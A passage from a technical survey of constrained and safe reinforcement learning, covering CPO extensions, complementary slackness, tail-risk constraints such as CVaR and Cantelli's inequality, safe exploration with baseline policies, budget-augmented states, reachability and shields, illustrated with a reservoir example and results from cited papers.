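If the agent started from a feasible policy and could compute this update exactly, it would never violate the limit. But the distance depends on the cost of a policy the agent hasn't tried, which C-TRPO estimates with the same surrogate as CPO. An error in that estimate can still take the agent over the limit, where the added term is undefined. The agent then takes recovery steps that only reduce cost. Milosevic and colleagues measure violation by strong regret and report smaller violations than with common constrained methods, with competitive returns.

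### Allowing an infeasible start

A poor initial policy can leave CPO with no feasible update from the beginning. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove this case by replacing the hard constraint with a penalty on the excess alone. In the original reservoir, the objective becomes

$$1 + p - \sigma\max(0,\; p - 0.3).$$

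For any $\sigma$ above 1, this is highest at $p = 0.3$. Unlike a penalty on every unserved day, this penalty singles out the right policy because it starts only at the limit. In general, $\sigma$ must be at least as large as the largest right multiplier, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Setting $\sigma$ too high does little harm in theory, and varying it from 5 to 40 had little effect in the experiments.

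The method, FCPO, keeps the trust region but allows any policy inside it as a candidate. Its worst-case bound is CPO's plus any predicted excess over the limit that remains after the update, or minus any predicted room below the limit. FCPO handles the sharp corner in the penalty with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem into simpler ones and solves them in turn. Sun and colleagues point out that the resulting weight on cost includes a sum of past errors, as in a PID controller; CPO's weight has no such term.

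Sun and colleagues tested FCPO on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. It had the highest reward of the five methods in every task and met the limit in all but the two Goal tasks, where its mean costs were 29.8 and 31.4, slightly above CPO's 26.5 and 30.3. CPO exceeded the limit in four of the eight tasks, although the paper describes it as the most consistent method at meeting constraints. One of those four results is doubtful because another method has identical figures for the same task, probably through a copying error.

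Sun and colleagues trained each model with one fixed seed, then tested it with ten other seeds and no randomness in its actions. On one task, this roughly doubled FCPO's reward, from about 47 to 96. Removing the randomness can also change the cost, which matters because a CMDP limits it. A reservoir controller that diverts with probability 0.3 would never divert if it always took its most likely action, and one that diverts with probability 0.6 would divert every day.

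## Why do learned policies settle on the limit, and how often do single episodes cross it?

Most of the policies in the previous sections end training with an average cost close to their limit, whether they were trained with a Lagrangian multiplier or CPO. Noise and poor tuning explain some of the small violations, but the optimal policy for the problem the designer posed usually has an average cost exactly at the limit. A reservoir controller that diverts less often than the limit allows loses reward and gains nothing in return.

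### Complementary slackness

Let $\pi^*$ be a best feasible policy and $\lambda^*$ a multiplier that minimises the dual function $g$. Then

$$\lambda^*\,\bigl(J_C(\pi^*) - d\bigr) = 0.$$

At least one of the two factors must be zero, so either cost has no price or the policy uses its whole allowance. This condition, *complementary slackness*, follows from the zero duality gap:

$$J(\pi^*) = g(\lambda^*) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - \lambda^*\bigl(J_C(\pi^*) - d\bigr) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*).$$

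The equality holds because the duality gap is zero. The first inequality holds because $g(\lambda^*)$ is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, and the second because $\pi^*$ is feasible. Since the two ends are equal, the term in the middle must be zero. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the condition separately for each constraint, so a policy with several limits may be exactly at some and well inside others. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) relates the same condition to competitive market equilibria, where leftover goods have a price of zero.

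A positive multiplier therefore means that the constraint is tight. The size of the multiplier also determines how much a policy loses by staying below the limit. For every policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + \lambda^*\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves an equivalent inequality for a program that chooses among controllers. A policy whose cost is $h$ below the limit gets at least $\lambda^* h$ less reward than the best feasible policy. To get $x$ more reward than the best feasible policy, a policy must exceed the limit by at least $x/\lambda^*$.

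The inequality also gives an upper bound on the multiplier when we apply it to a policy known to be strictly feasible. "Always supply" earns 0.3 less than the best reservoir policy and leaves 0.3 of the allowance unused, so $\lambda^*$ is at most $0.3/0.3 = 1$, which is its actual value.

An optimal policy can stay inside the limit only if $\lambda^* = 0$, which happens when extra cost brings no extra reward. This may have been true of Walker2d in Tessler and colleagues' experiments, where PPO met the torque limit without any penalty. Learned policies can also stay inside because training ends while the multiplier is still high after an earlier violation, or before the agent has learned how to gain reward from extra cost. Some algorithms deliberately keep the policy away from the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained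 Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training is often unstable near the limit, so they add an incentive to stay inside and a penalty that grows before the policy reaches it.

### What a mean of 25 allows

Suppose a policy has a cost of 10 in 90% of episodes and 160 in the other 10%. Its mean cost is $9 + 16 = 25$. With a limit of 25, the policy is exactly on the limit and therefore feasible, although one episode in ten has a cost more than six times the limit.

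Single episodes cross the limit even without such extremes. In ten-day reservoir episodes with a limit of three unserved days on average, the policy that diverts each day with probability 0.3 has more than three unserved days in 35% of episodes.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran each final policy for 100 episodes on Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, then averaged the costs of the ten worst episodes. On PointGoal1, where a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, CPO's mean cost was 19, below the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Three other algorithms had almost nine times CPO's return, but their mean costs were 47 to 52, about twice the limit, and their worst-tenth averages were 110 to 134. Across five algorithms and three tasks, the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

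Theoretical guarantees that hold "with high probability" can be misleading about single episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit. Any one of those policies may still produce episodes with costs far above the limit.

### Noise at the limit

An agent at the limit also has to judge its own cost from a small sample. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, had 16 episodes per update in some navigation tasks and 40 in others. With 16 episodes, the policy that costs 10 or 160 produces no expensive episode in 19% of batches, and its measured mean is then 10. In another 33% of batches there is exactly one, for a measured mean of 19.4. In the remaining 49% the measured mean is at least 28.75. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

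A policy exactly on the limit will have a measured mean cost below it in about half of all batches, and so appear to have room to spare. If the limit is 25 and a batch has a measured mean of 10, CPO can choose an update that it predicts will add 15 to the cost, even though the policy is already at the limit. The next measurement may correct the error, but by then the agent has run the higher-cost policy. An agent that stayed well below the limit could make the same mistake without violating the constraint.

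Noise can also affect the choice of a final policy. If a designer saves many policies during training and keeps the one with the highest return among those that appear feasible, the selection favours policies whose measured cost was too low by chance.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

To limit bad episodes directly, the designer has to replace the mean with a measure of the expensive end of the distribution. For an episode's total cost $C$ and a share of episodes $\varepsilon$, the *value at risk* (VaR) is the smallest cost that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of episodes exceed:

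$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min\{\eta : \Pr(C > \eta) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share $\varepsilon$ of episodes. It has a form that is convenient for optimisation:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_\eta \left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,E\bigl[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\bigr]\right\}.$$

For the policy that costs 10 in 90% of episodes and 160 in the rest, the two measures are:

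| Share of episodes, $\varepsilon$ | VaR | CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10 | 85 |
| 10% | 10 | 160 |
| 5% | 160 | 160 |

A limit of 25 on VaR means that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of episodes may cost more than 25. This policy meets the limit for $\varepsilon = 10\%$, and would still meet it if the bad episodes cost 1,000 instead of 160. CVaR, however, would rise to 1,000. CVaR is never smaller than VaR, so keeping CVaR within the limit keeps VaR within it too. But CVaR is hard to estimate, because a batch of 16 episodes contains only one or two from the worst tenth.

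### Cantelli's inequality

An alternative is to estimate only the mean and standard deviation, which every episode in the batch helps to determine, and infer how likely expensive episodes are. Cantelli's inequality does this without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. If $C$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then for any $k > 0$

$$\Pr(C \ge \mu + k) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + k^2}.$$

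Setting $k = d - \mu$ and rearranging, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1} \;\le\; d.$$

If the limit is 25, the standard deviation is 5 and an episode may cross the limit with a 5% chance, the square root is 4.36. The mean cost can then be at most about 3.2, which is about an eighth of the limit. If costs followed a normal distribution, the mean could be as high as 16.8.

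The bound is this strict because a few cost distributions meet it exactly. A policy with a cost of about 2.1 in 95% of episodes and 25 in the other 5% has a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 5, and it reaches the limit in 5% of episodes. No tighter guarantee is possible from the mean and standard deviation alone.

### Assuming a normal distribution

An early trust-region method, TRC, did assume that costs are normally distributed. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, used the formula for the CVaR of a normal distribution,

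$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \mu + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon))}{\varepsilon}\,\sigma,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. For the worst 12.5% of episodes, which they chose to limit, this is $\mu + 1.65\sigma$. One network predicts the mean cost and another the mean squared cost, and the two together give $\sigma$. TRC then updates the policy as CPO does, with a surrogate for CVaR in place of the one for average cost.

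In simulation, with a limit equivalent to 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, TRC's CVaR was 16 to 19 and CPO's was 41 to 58. But Kim and Oh calculated these figures with the same formula, which assumes costs are normally distributed. For the policy whose episodes have a cost of either 10 or 160, the formula gives a CVaR of 104 for the worst tenth of episodes, while the true value is 160.

The trained policies also ran on a real wheeled robot, for ten episodes each. TRC's policy never hit an obstacle, while CPO's did in four episodes and earned about a quarter as much reward. This is good evidence that TRC was safer than CPO on that robot, but with only ten episodes, TRC's true collision rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

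### Cantelli's inequality inside CPO

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use Cantelli's inequality instead of the normal formula. Their algorithm, Canary, extends CPO with the two constraints

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\right)\sigma^2 - (d-\mu)^2 \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu \le d.$$

CPO's surrogates need a cost that adds up over steps, and the square of a total does not. Canary therefore adds the running total $y_t$ to the state and uses the identity

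$$C^2 = \sum_t \left(c_t^2 + 2\,y_t c_t\right).$$

In an episode with three unserved days, the terms are 1, 3 and 5, which add up to $3^2$. If no policy in the trust region meets both constraints, Canary first brings the mean within the limit and then works on the Cantelli constraint.

Tangri and Calliess required that no more than 2% of episodes exceed the limit. They tested the methods on three tasks, with 30 runs of each method: an ant robot with a limited battery, a navigation task, and a small grid of icy squares. Each cell shows the share of episodes over the limit, followed by the return, both averaged over the second half of training.

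| | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4%, 1321 | 51.2%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 1.0 |
| CPO, limiting the share directly | 3.0%, 203 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 0.96 |
| CPO with a CVaR constraint | 3.8%, 123 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%, 81 | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 0.67 |

Canary had the fewest violations in every task, and 82 of its 90 runs stayed below 2%. It also had the lowest return of the constrained methods in the table, at about 6% of unconstrained PPO's in the first two tasks. On IcyLake, CPO with a CVaR constraint averaged almost exactly 2% violations and had a 39% higher return than Canary, but only about half its runs were at or below 2%.

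Canary never satisfied its own constraint in EcoAnt or PointGoal. The limit was about 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the mean, respectively, for which Cantelli's inequality gives maximum violation rates of 2.6% and 3.8%. Canary still met the 2% target, with actual rates of 0.2% and 1.1%, because the inequality is conservative. A normal distribution would have predicted rates of about one in a billion and one in ten million. For these agents, the normal assumption underestimated the violation rate by a factor of between ten thousand and several million, while Cantelli's bound overestimated it by a factor of between 3 and 13.

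### Comparing costs with a safe reference

SteinGate, the method of Chemingui and colleagues, checks whether the costs of recent episodes look like those of a safe policy. The designer specifies a reference distribution, including the acceptable share of episodes over the limit. The algorithm divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1. It adds up the excess share of violations, any shortfall in cost-free episodes and the kernelized Stein discrepancy, which measures how far the other costs depart from the reference. This discrepancy can be computed from only samples from the agent and the slope of the logarithm of the reference density.

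Multiplying the total by a fixed weight gives an estimate of the risk. If the estimate is within the risk budget, CPO uses the next update to increase reward. Otherwise, it uses the update only to reduce cost.

The default reference for episodes with some cost but no violation is a beta distribution with a mean of 2/7 of the limit, or about 7 when the limit is 25, so the method aims for typical costs far below the limit. The table shows the share of episodes in the last fifth of training that stayed within the limit of 25, followed by those episodes' average return. EVO models the most expensive episodes with extreme value theory, Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's state, and Simmer also varies that budget during training.

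| | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointCircle1 | CarCircle1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | 25.8%, 19.21 | 25.7%, 22.86 | 77.5%, 47.16 | 57.8%, 18.24 |
| Sauté | 56.3%, 14.26 | 57.5%, 17.54 | 99.2%, 41.25 | 99.8%, 14.31 |
| Simmer | 85.8%, 12.33 | 69.8%, 15.62 | 91.5%, 40.80 | 97.7%, 14.51 |
| EVO | 98.8%, 3.68 | 99.7%, 3.23 | 99.0%, 44.27 | 99.5%, 15.64 |
| SteinGate | 98.7%, 9.77 | 99.8%, 12.65 | 99.2%, 46.15 | 99.7%, 16.77 |

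With CPO, about three quarters of the episodes in the two Goal tasks went over the limit. SteinGate reduced this to around 1% or less, but its return was a little over half of CPO's. In the two Circle tasks, its return was only 2% and 8% lower than CPO's. In both Goal tasks, the older methods Sauté and Simmer went over the limit far more often than SteinGate, but they had higher returns on the episodes that stayed within it. Chemingui and colleagues nevertheless write that SteinGate consistently had higher feasible returns than both.

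SteinGate treats a cost of 26 and a cost of 160 as the same violation, so like VaR it controls how often episodes exceed the limit, not by how much. The proof that its estimate is an upper bound on the risk requires a weight of at least 1, but the experiments weight the discrepancy between the reference and the costs within the limit by 0.1, so the proof does not cover them.

### Training to a stricter limit

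A designer can also keep the algorithm unchanged and train with a stricter limit, such as 15 when the real limit is 25. If the policy settles on the stricter limit, the *margin* is 10.

If the aim is to keep the expected cost within the real limit despite noisy measurements, statistics can supply the margin. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, add a term to the measured cost that depends on the spread $S$ of $n$ independent samples, their maximum possible value $R$ and the accepted chance of error $\delta$:

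$$\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\log(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7R\log(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The policy that costs 10 or 160 has a standard deviation of 45. If an episode could cost up to 1,000 and $\delta$ is 5%, the formula gives a margin of about 4 with 4,096 episodes. With 16 episodes it gives about 600, which no policy can meet because the limit is only 25. Lim and Yoo run many simulations in parallel, each contributing a short segment of an episode. They add a second term because earlier policies influenced the states where those segments start. This kind of margin helps keep the average cost under the limit but may leave the worst episodes almost unchanged.

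To reduce the number of episodes that cross the limit, the designer can try several stricter limits and count the violations under each. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this search require less training because one trained policy can follow different cost budgets. The designer still needs to test the best budget on new episodes.

In the ten-day reservoir episodes, lowering the daily probability of diverting from 0.3 to 0.15 reduces the share of episodes with more than three unserved days from 35% to 5%, but it also reduces the return from 1.3 to 1.15 a day. Cantelli's inequality would require a probability of about 0.04 for the same 5%, which would reduce the return to 1.04. A controller that counts the unserved days needs no margin and keeps the full 1.3, because it can prevent episodes with too many unserved days without diverting less often overall.

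How much a margin reduces the best return depends on the slope of the curve that relates that return to the limit. That slope is the multiplier, and it never falls as the limit tightens. In the dry-day reservoir with a limit of 0.3, the second 0.1 of margin reduces the return twice as much as the first. On a flat part of the curve, like the middle range that Spoor and colleagues found for Hopper, a margin reduces the return only a little. A margin also leaves some room for conditions to change after training.

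Tetteh and Fleming kept the worst episodes within the limit on one task but not on another. On HalfCheetah, where cost counts the steps on which a running robot exceeds a speed threshold, they brought even the worst tenth of episodes within the limit of 25, with a return near 2,900. The robot can run just below the threshold, and a few faster steps out of 1,000 add little cost. Training ordinary Lagrangian methods to stricter limits also produced safe running policies, though with only one run per setting. On PointGoal1, stronger constraints of four kinds drove the return towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost above about 130. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie in places the robot has to cross to reach its goals.

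SteinGate's results on PointGoal1 suggest that the collapse is avoidable, since almost 99% of its episodes stayed within the same limit with a return of 9.77. The two teams measured different things, but Chemingui and colleagues also trained for ten million steps, while Tetteh and Fleming trained for at most one million. Some of the drop in return that a margin appears to cause in navigation may therefore come from agents that had not yet learned to avoid hazards and reach goals at the same time.

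## Can a floor hold at every step, even while the agent is learning?

The navigation agents in the previous section learned where the hazards were by running into them. An agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment can't find out any other way, so no algorithm can guarantee that it stays within a limit from its first step. *Safe exploration* is the problem of learning with such a guarantee. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), it differs from safe reinforcement learning in general because every intermediate policy must be safe, not only the final one. This is possible only if the designer gives the agent some prior knowledge. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the constraints, the robot's dynamics and previously collected data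 as examples.

Most algorithms for the average constraint don't try to guarantee safety during training. Wachi and colleagues list 18 that learn by acting in the environment, and only the one in *DOPE* (2021) provides this guarantee. They also list eight algorithms for a fixed per-step constraint, seven of which provide it. An agent that learns only from recorded data takes no risks during training, but its policy isn't tested in the real environment until deployment.

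### Starting from a policy known to be safe

Suppose that diverting the reservoir's water leaves the households unserved only half the time. With a limit of 0.3, the best policy then diverts on 60% of days. The controller doesn't know this proportion, only that supplying never leaves anyone without water. It can still divert on 30% of days from the start, because that would meet the limit even if every diverted day were an unserved one. After $n$ diverted days, of which a share $\hat c$ went unserved, the true share is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

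$$u = \hat c + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The controller can therefore divert with probability $0.3/u$. If $\hat c$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 1%, it can divert on 46% of days after 100 diverted days and on 55% after 1,000. The share rises toward 60%, and the controller's average cost never exceeds the limit as long as the bound holds.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, apply this idea to environments with many states and unknown transition probabilities. For each state and action at each step of an episode, their agent adds the following amount to its estimate of the cost:

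$$(1 + H|S|)\sqrt{Z/N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action there, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, $|S|$ the number of states and $Z$ a logarithmic factor. The 1 allows for error in the estimated cost, and $H|S|$ for error in the estimated transition probabilities. The agent may run any policy whose expected cost is within the limit under these pessimistic estimates. It picks the one with the highest return under optimistic estimates of reward, which favour actions it has rarely tried.

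At first, the estimates may be so pessimistic that no policy passes, not even one that the designer knows to be safe. The agent therefore runs the known safe policy until that policy's pessimistic cost estimate falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. Policies close to the safe one then pass too, and the agent can start to explore. The algorithm in *DOPE* handles the same problem by running a safe baseline policy for a set number of episodes.

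The resulting theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and costs and rewards between 0 and 1 that the agent observes with independent, zero-mean noise. The agent must also know a policy whose expected cost $c^0$ is strictly below the limit $d$. (The main proof assumes that it knows the value of $c^0$ too, though the paper relaxes this.) Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the $K$ policies it runs has an expected cost within the limit, and its total shortfall in return is at most of order

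$$\frac{H^3}{d-c^0}\sqrt{|S|^3|A|K} \;+\; \frac{H^5|S|^3|A|}{\min\{(d-c^0)^2,\; d-c^0\}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues call this zero constraint violation, though it covers only each policy's expected cost, not single episodes.

The guarantee weakens as the safe policy's slack, $d-c^0$, shrinks. The agent can try an unfamiliar policy by choosing at random between it and the safe policy at the start of each episode. If the unfamiliar policy's pessimistic cost is $u$, the agent can choose it in a share $(d-c^0)/(u-c^0)$ of episodes. With a daily limit of 0.3 and $u=1$, that share is 30% if the safe policy's cost is 0, but only 7% if it is 0.25. The agent must also know the safe policy's cost to within about half the slack before it can try anything else. The estimation error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the slack can quadruple the time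 this takes. With five states, five actions, ten-step episodes and a slack of 0.5, the bound on the number of episodes spent on the safe policy is about 25 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case bound, but it means the theorem guarantees little for a system that runs one episode a day.

Liu and colleagues prove a weaker result for an agent that knows only that some policy has cost $c^0$, but not which policy. Their second algorithm updates a multiplier using a limit lowered by a small margin, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the episode number. The total violation then stays below a constant however long the agent runs. But this total is weak regret, so later safe episodes can offset early unsafe ones. The constant also grows with the number of episodes it takes for the margin to fall below half the slack, about 100 billion episodes in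 the five-state example. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a stricter result, in which violations can occur during an initial estimation phase but, with high probability, every later policy is safe.

An agent can also stay safe by taking small enough steps. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an algorithm in which each update can reduce the agent's distance from a limit by at most half of the lower confidence bound on that distance. If the agent estimates the distance as 4, give or take 1, the lower bound is 3, so the next update can reduce the distance by at most 1.5. Under the paper's assumptions, with high probability, every policy the agent explores keeps some distance from every limit.

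### Returning to the safe policy in mid-episode

The algorithms of Liu and colleagues choose a policy before each episode and keep to it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that makes a choice at every step. SOOPER starts with a conservative policy, which may come from a simulator or recorded data, and learns a model of the dynamics that includes an estimate of its own uncertainty. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the conservative policy. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the conservative policy acts.

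For instance, suppose a ten-day reservoir episode has a limit of three unserved days. By the fourth day, one day has gone unserved, and the agent proposes to divert water, which may cause another. The conservative policy would supply water on the remaining six days, but the model's uncertainty still requires an allowance of 0.2 unserved days for each of them. The sum is $1 + 1 + 1.2 = 3.2$, which is above the limit, so the controller supplies water instead. Once more data has reduced the allowance to 0.05 a day, the sum is 2.3 and the controller diverts.

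SOOPER trains its exploring policy inside the learned model, where an episode ends whenever the conservative policy would have taken over. The agent's final reward is then a pessimistic estimate of the reward the conservative policy would earn from that point on. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely earn more. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, because reducing that uncertainty lets more policies pass the check.

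Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the conservative policy is safe, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the designer knows how quickly the dynamics, reward and cost can change from one state to the next. The model's uncertainty estimates must also be accurate. The experiments took these estimates from the disagreement between several neural networks, which may or may not meet that condition. SOOPER's highest cost during training still stayed within the limit in all five simulated tasks. The researchers also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Averaged over five runs, the car's reward rose to roughly double that of the conservative policy, and the cost stayed within the limit throughout.

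### Putting the remaining budget in the state

To hold a limit in every episode, a policy has to know how much cost it can still incur. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, put this information in the state. The remaining budget $z$ starts each episode at the limit, $z_0 = d$, and after each step the environment subtracts the cost $c_t$:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

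When cost is not discounted, as in their experiments, this is subtraction. The policy observes $z$ along with everything else. The agent receives the ordinary reward while $z$ is at least 0 and a penalty of $-n$ per step once $z$ is negative. No constraint remains, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy.

This works because costs are never negative, so the episode's total is within the limit exactly when the budget never falls below zero. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the whole episode is equivalent to a per-step constraint, in which no step's cost may exceed the remaining budget.

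Sootla and colleagues aim to satisfy the limit *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1. They prove that an optimal policy does so if the penalty is infinite and some policy can avoid it. Training needs a finite penalty $n$, which again allows some risk. On the last day of a reservoir episode, suppose the controller can earn 1 safely, or 2 with a chance $q$ of overspending the budget and receiving $-n$ instead. The gamble earns more on average if $q$ is below $1/(n+2)$. With $n = 200$, the value in the double-pendulum experiments, the controller would accept any risk below about 0.5%. As $n$ grows, the best achievable value approaches that of the problem with an infinite penalty, but very large penalties can disrupt training. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit, while values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it.

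A Lagrangian multiplier, by contrast, penalises the first unit of cost in an episode as heavily as the hundredth. It also allows low-cost episodes to offset high-cost ones. In the double-pendulum task, CPO and a Lagrangian method learned to favour reward from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average cost met the limit, but the cost of individual episodes varied widely. When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the budget from the state, the policy had no information about how much budget remained, so it left much of it unused and performed the task worse.

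In a simpler pendulum task, no test episode exceeded the limit when the state included the budget, while some did with CPO and the Lagrangian methods. Sootla and colleagues describe these policies as safe with probability 1, but they tested policies from five training runs on 100 episodes each, and 500 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of 0.6% (at 95% confidence). A few episodes exceeded the limit on Safety Gym, and many did in the later SteinGate experiments. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent violations during training, because the agent learns what uses up the budget by exceeding it.

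### States that are safe now but lead to harm

To satisfy a constraint at every step, an agent must avoid both the forbidden states and any state from which it can't help reaching them. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses a test problem in which an object moves along a line and must stay within 5 units of the centre. It can accelerate or brake at no more than 0.5, so stopping from a speed $v$ takes a distance of at least $v^2/(2 \times 0.5) = v^2$. At position 4, an object moving outwards at speed 1 can just stop in time. At speed 1.1 it needs 1.21 units and has only 1, so it will cross the edge however hard it brakes, even though it hasn't yet violated the constraint.

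Let $h(s)$ be positive when state $s$ breaks the constraint. For example, if the agent must stay within a distance of 5 from the centre, $h(s)$ can be its distance from the centre minus 5. The *safe set* contains the states where $h(s) \le 0$. The *feasible set* contains only those from which some policy can keep $h$ at or below 0 forever. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) also defines a feasible set for each policy, since a good driver may be able to stop in time from a state where a bad driver could not.

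Yu and colleagues find the feasible set by learning the worst value of $h$ that lies ahead:

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_{t\ge 0} h(s_t) = \max\{h(s),\; V_h^\pi(s')\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state under policy $\pi$. For the object at position 4 with speed 1.1, $h$ is $-1$ now, but even with full braking the worst value ahead is $+0.21$. The recursion on the right lets a critic learn $V_h$ much as it learns the return, though Yu and colleagues add discounting so that the estimates converge.

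The condition $V_h^\pi(s) \le 0$ has to hold separately for every feasible starting state, so one multiplier isn't enough. A price high enough to slow the object near the edge would also make it too cautious in the middle. Yu and colleagues therefore use a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ that depends on the state, and train the policy to maximise the average of

$$V^\pi(s) - \lambda(s)\,V_h^\pi(s),$$

where $V^\pi$ is the expected return from $s$. Where $V_h$ is negative, the multiplier falls towards 0 and the agent can pursue reward. From a state outside the feasible set, no policy can bring $V_h$ down to 0, so the multiplier rises until it reaches a ceiling set by the designer. (A neural network computes $\lambda(s)$, and augmented Lagrangian methods address its tendency to oscillate.)

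Yu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5. The circle extended beyond these limits, so even the best safe policy had to leave the circle in places. The trained policy stayed within the limits and otherwise followed the circle closely, while an ordinary Lagrangian method got a higher return by breaking them. But the method caused more violations early in training because it explores right up to the edge of the feasible set. Yu and colleagues say it provides safety after convergence, not during learning.

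Günster and colleagues describe two practical difficulties with learning such a value, which in their case is the expected total of future violations. First, the network's estimate is always slightly above zero, so a threshold of zero would prevent exploration. They adjust the threshold according to the cost the agent actually incurs. Second, the network forgets and starts to underestimate the danger as the agent becomes safer, because recent experience contains fewer violations. They therefore keep a separate store of unsafe experiences and include some of them in every training batch.

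### Checking each action against a model

If the designer has a model of the dynamics, a program can compute the feasible set in advance, so the agent doesn't have to discover it through violations. A *shield* then checks each proposed action against this set at run time. Wachi and colleagues connect shields with constraints written in formal languages such as linear temporal logic, which can express rules about sequences of events.

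In the following grid, a robot can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. On the slope, every action ends with the robot sliding into the pit.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | | | | Goal |
| **B** | | Robot | Slope | Pit |

The program starts with every cell except the pit and removes any cell where all actions lead outside the remaining set. It repeats this until nothing changes. Here it removes B3, the slope, in the first pass and nothing in the second.

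Suppose the policy in B2 gives "right" a probability of 0.7, "up" 0.2 and "left" 0.1, and proposes "right". The shield blocks the move because B3 is no longer in the set. A check that looked only one step ahead would let the robot onto the slope, since B3 isn't the pit. The shield can then choose between the other two actions in their original proportions, so the robot moves up with probability 2/3 and left with probability 1/3. From A2 it can still reach the goal through A3. The robot never enters the pit, even with an untrained policy, as long as the model is correct.

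Now suppose that every action in row A has a 1% chance of making the robot slip down a cell. A shield that rules out all risk first removes A4, from which the robot could slip into the pit, and B3. It then removes A3, from which the robot could slip onto the slope. The robot is safe in the four cells on the left but can never reach the goal. To let it reach the goal, the shield has to allow some probability of harm. Günster and colleagues write that hard per-step constraints can't be enforced in stochastic environments, and they limit the probability of violation instead. Judging by the grid, this is slightly too strong. A hard constraint can hold despite randomness if the designer can list every possible outcome and the agent can avoid the bad ones, but the agent may then be unable to do the task at all.

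A list of cells doesn't work for continuous motion. A *control barrier function* instead limits how quickly the system may approach the boundary. In the form that Yu and colleagues use as a baseline, the condition is

$$\dot h(s) + \mu h(s) \le 0, \qquad 0 < \mu < 1.$$

For the object on the line, the condition limits the speed towards an edge to $\mu$ times the distance to it. The permitted speed shrinks with the distance, so the object never crosses the edge, provided it can brake hard enough. Moving at the highest permitted speed at distance $g$ requires a deceleration of $\mu^2 g$. If $\mu$ is 0.5 and the edge is 10 units away, the required deceleration is 2.5, five times what the object can manage. With $\mu = 0.2$ the braking is always sufficient, but the permitted speed at a distance of 1 is only 0.2, although the object could stop safely from a speed of 1.

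This caution also appeared in the quadrotor experiment. Yu and colleagues trained a policy with a barrier condition, and it never broke the altitude limits, but it flew horizontally instead of following the circle. They used the condition as a training constraint, not as a filter on actions, so the result shows how restrictive the condition can be but doesn't test how well it protects at run time.

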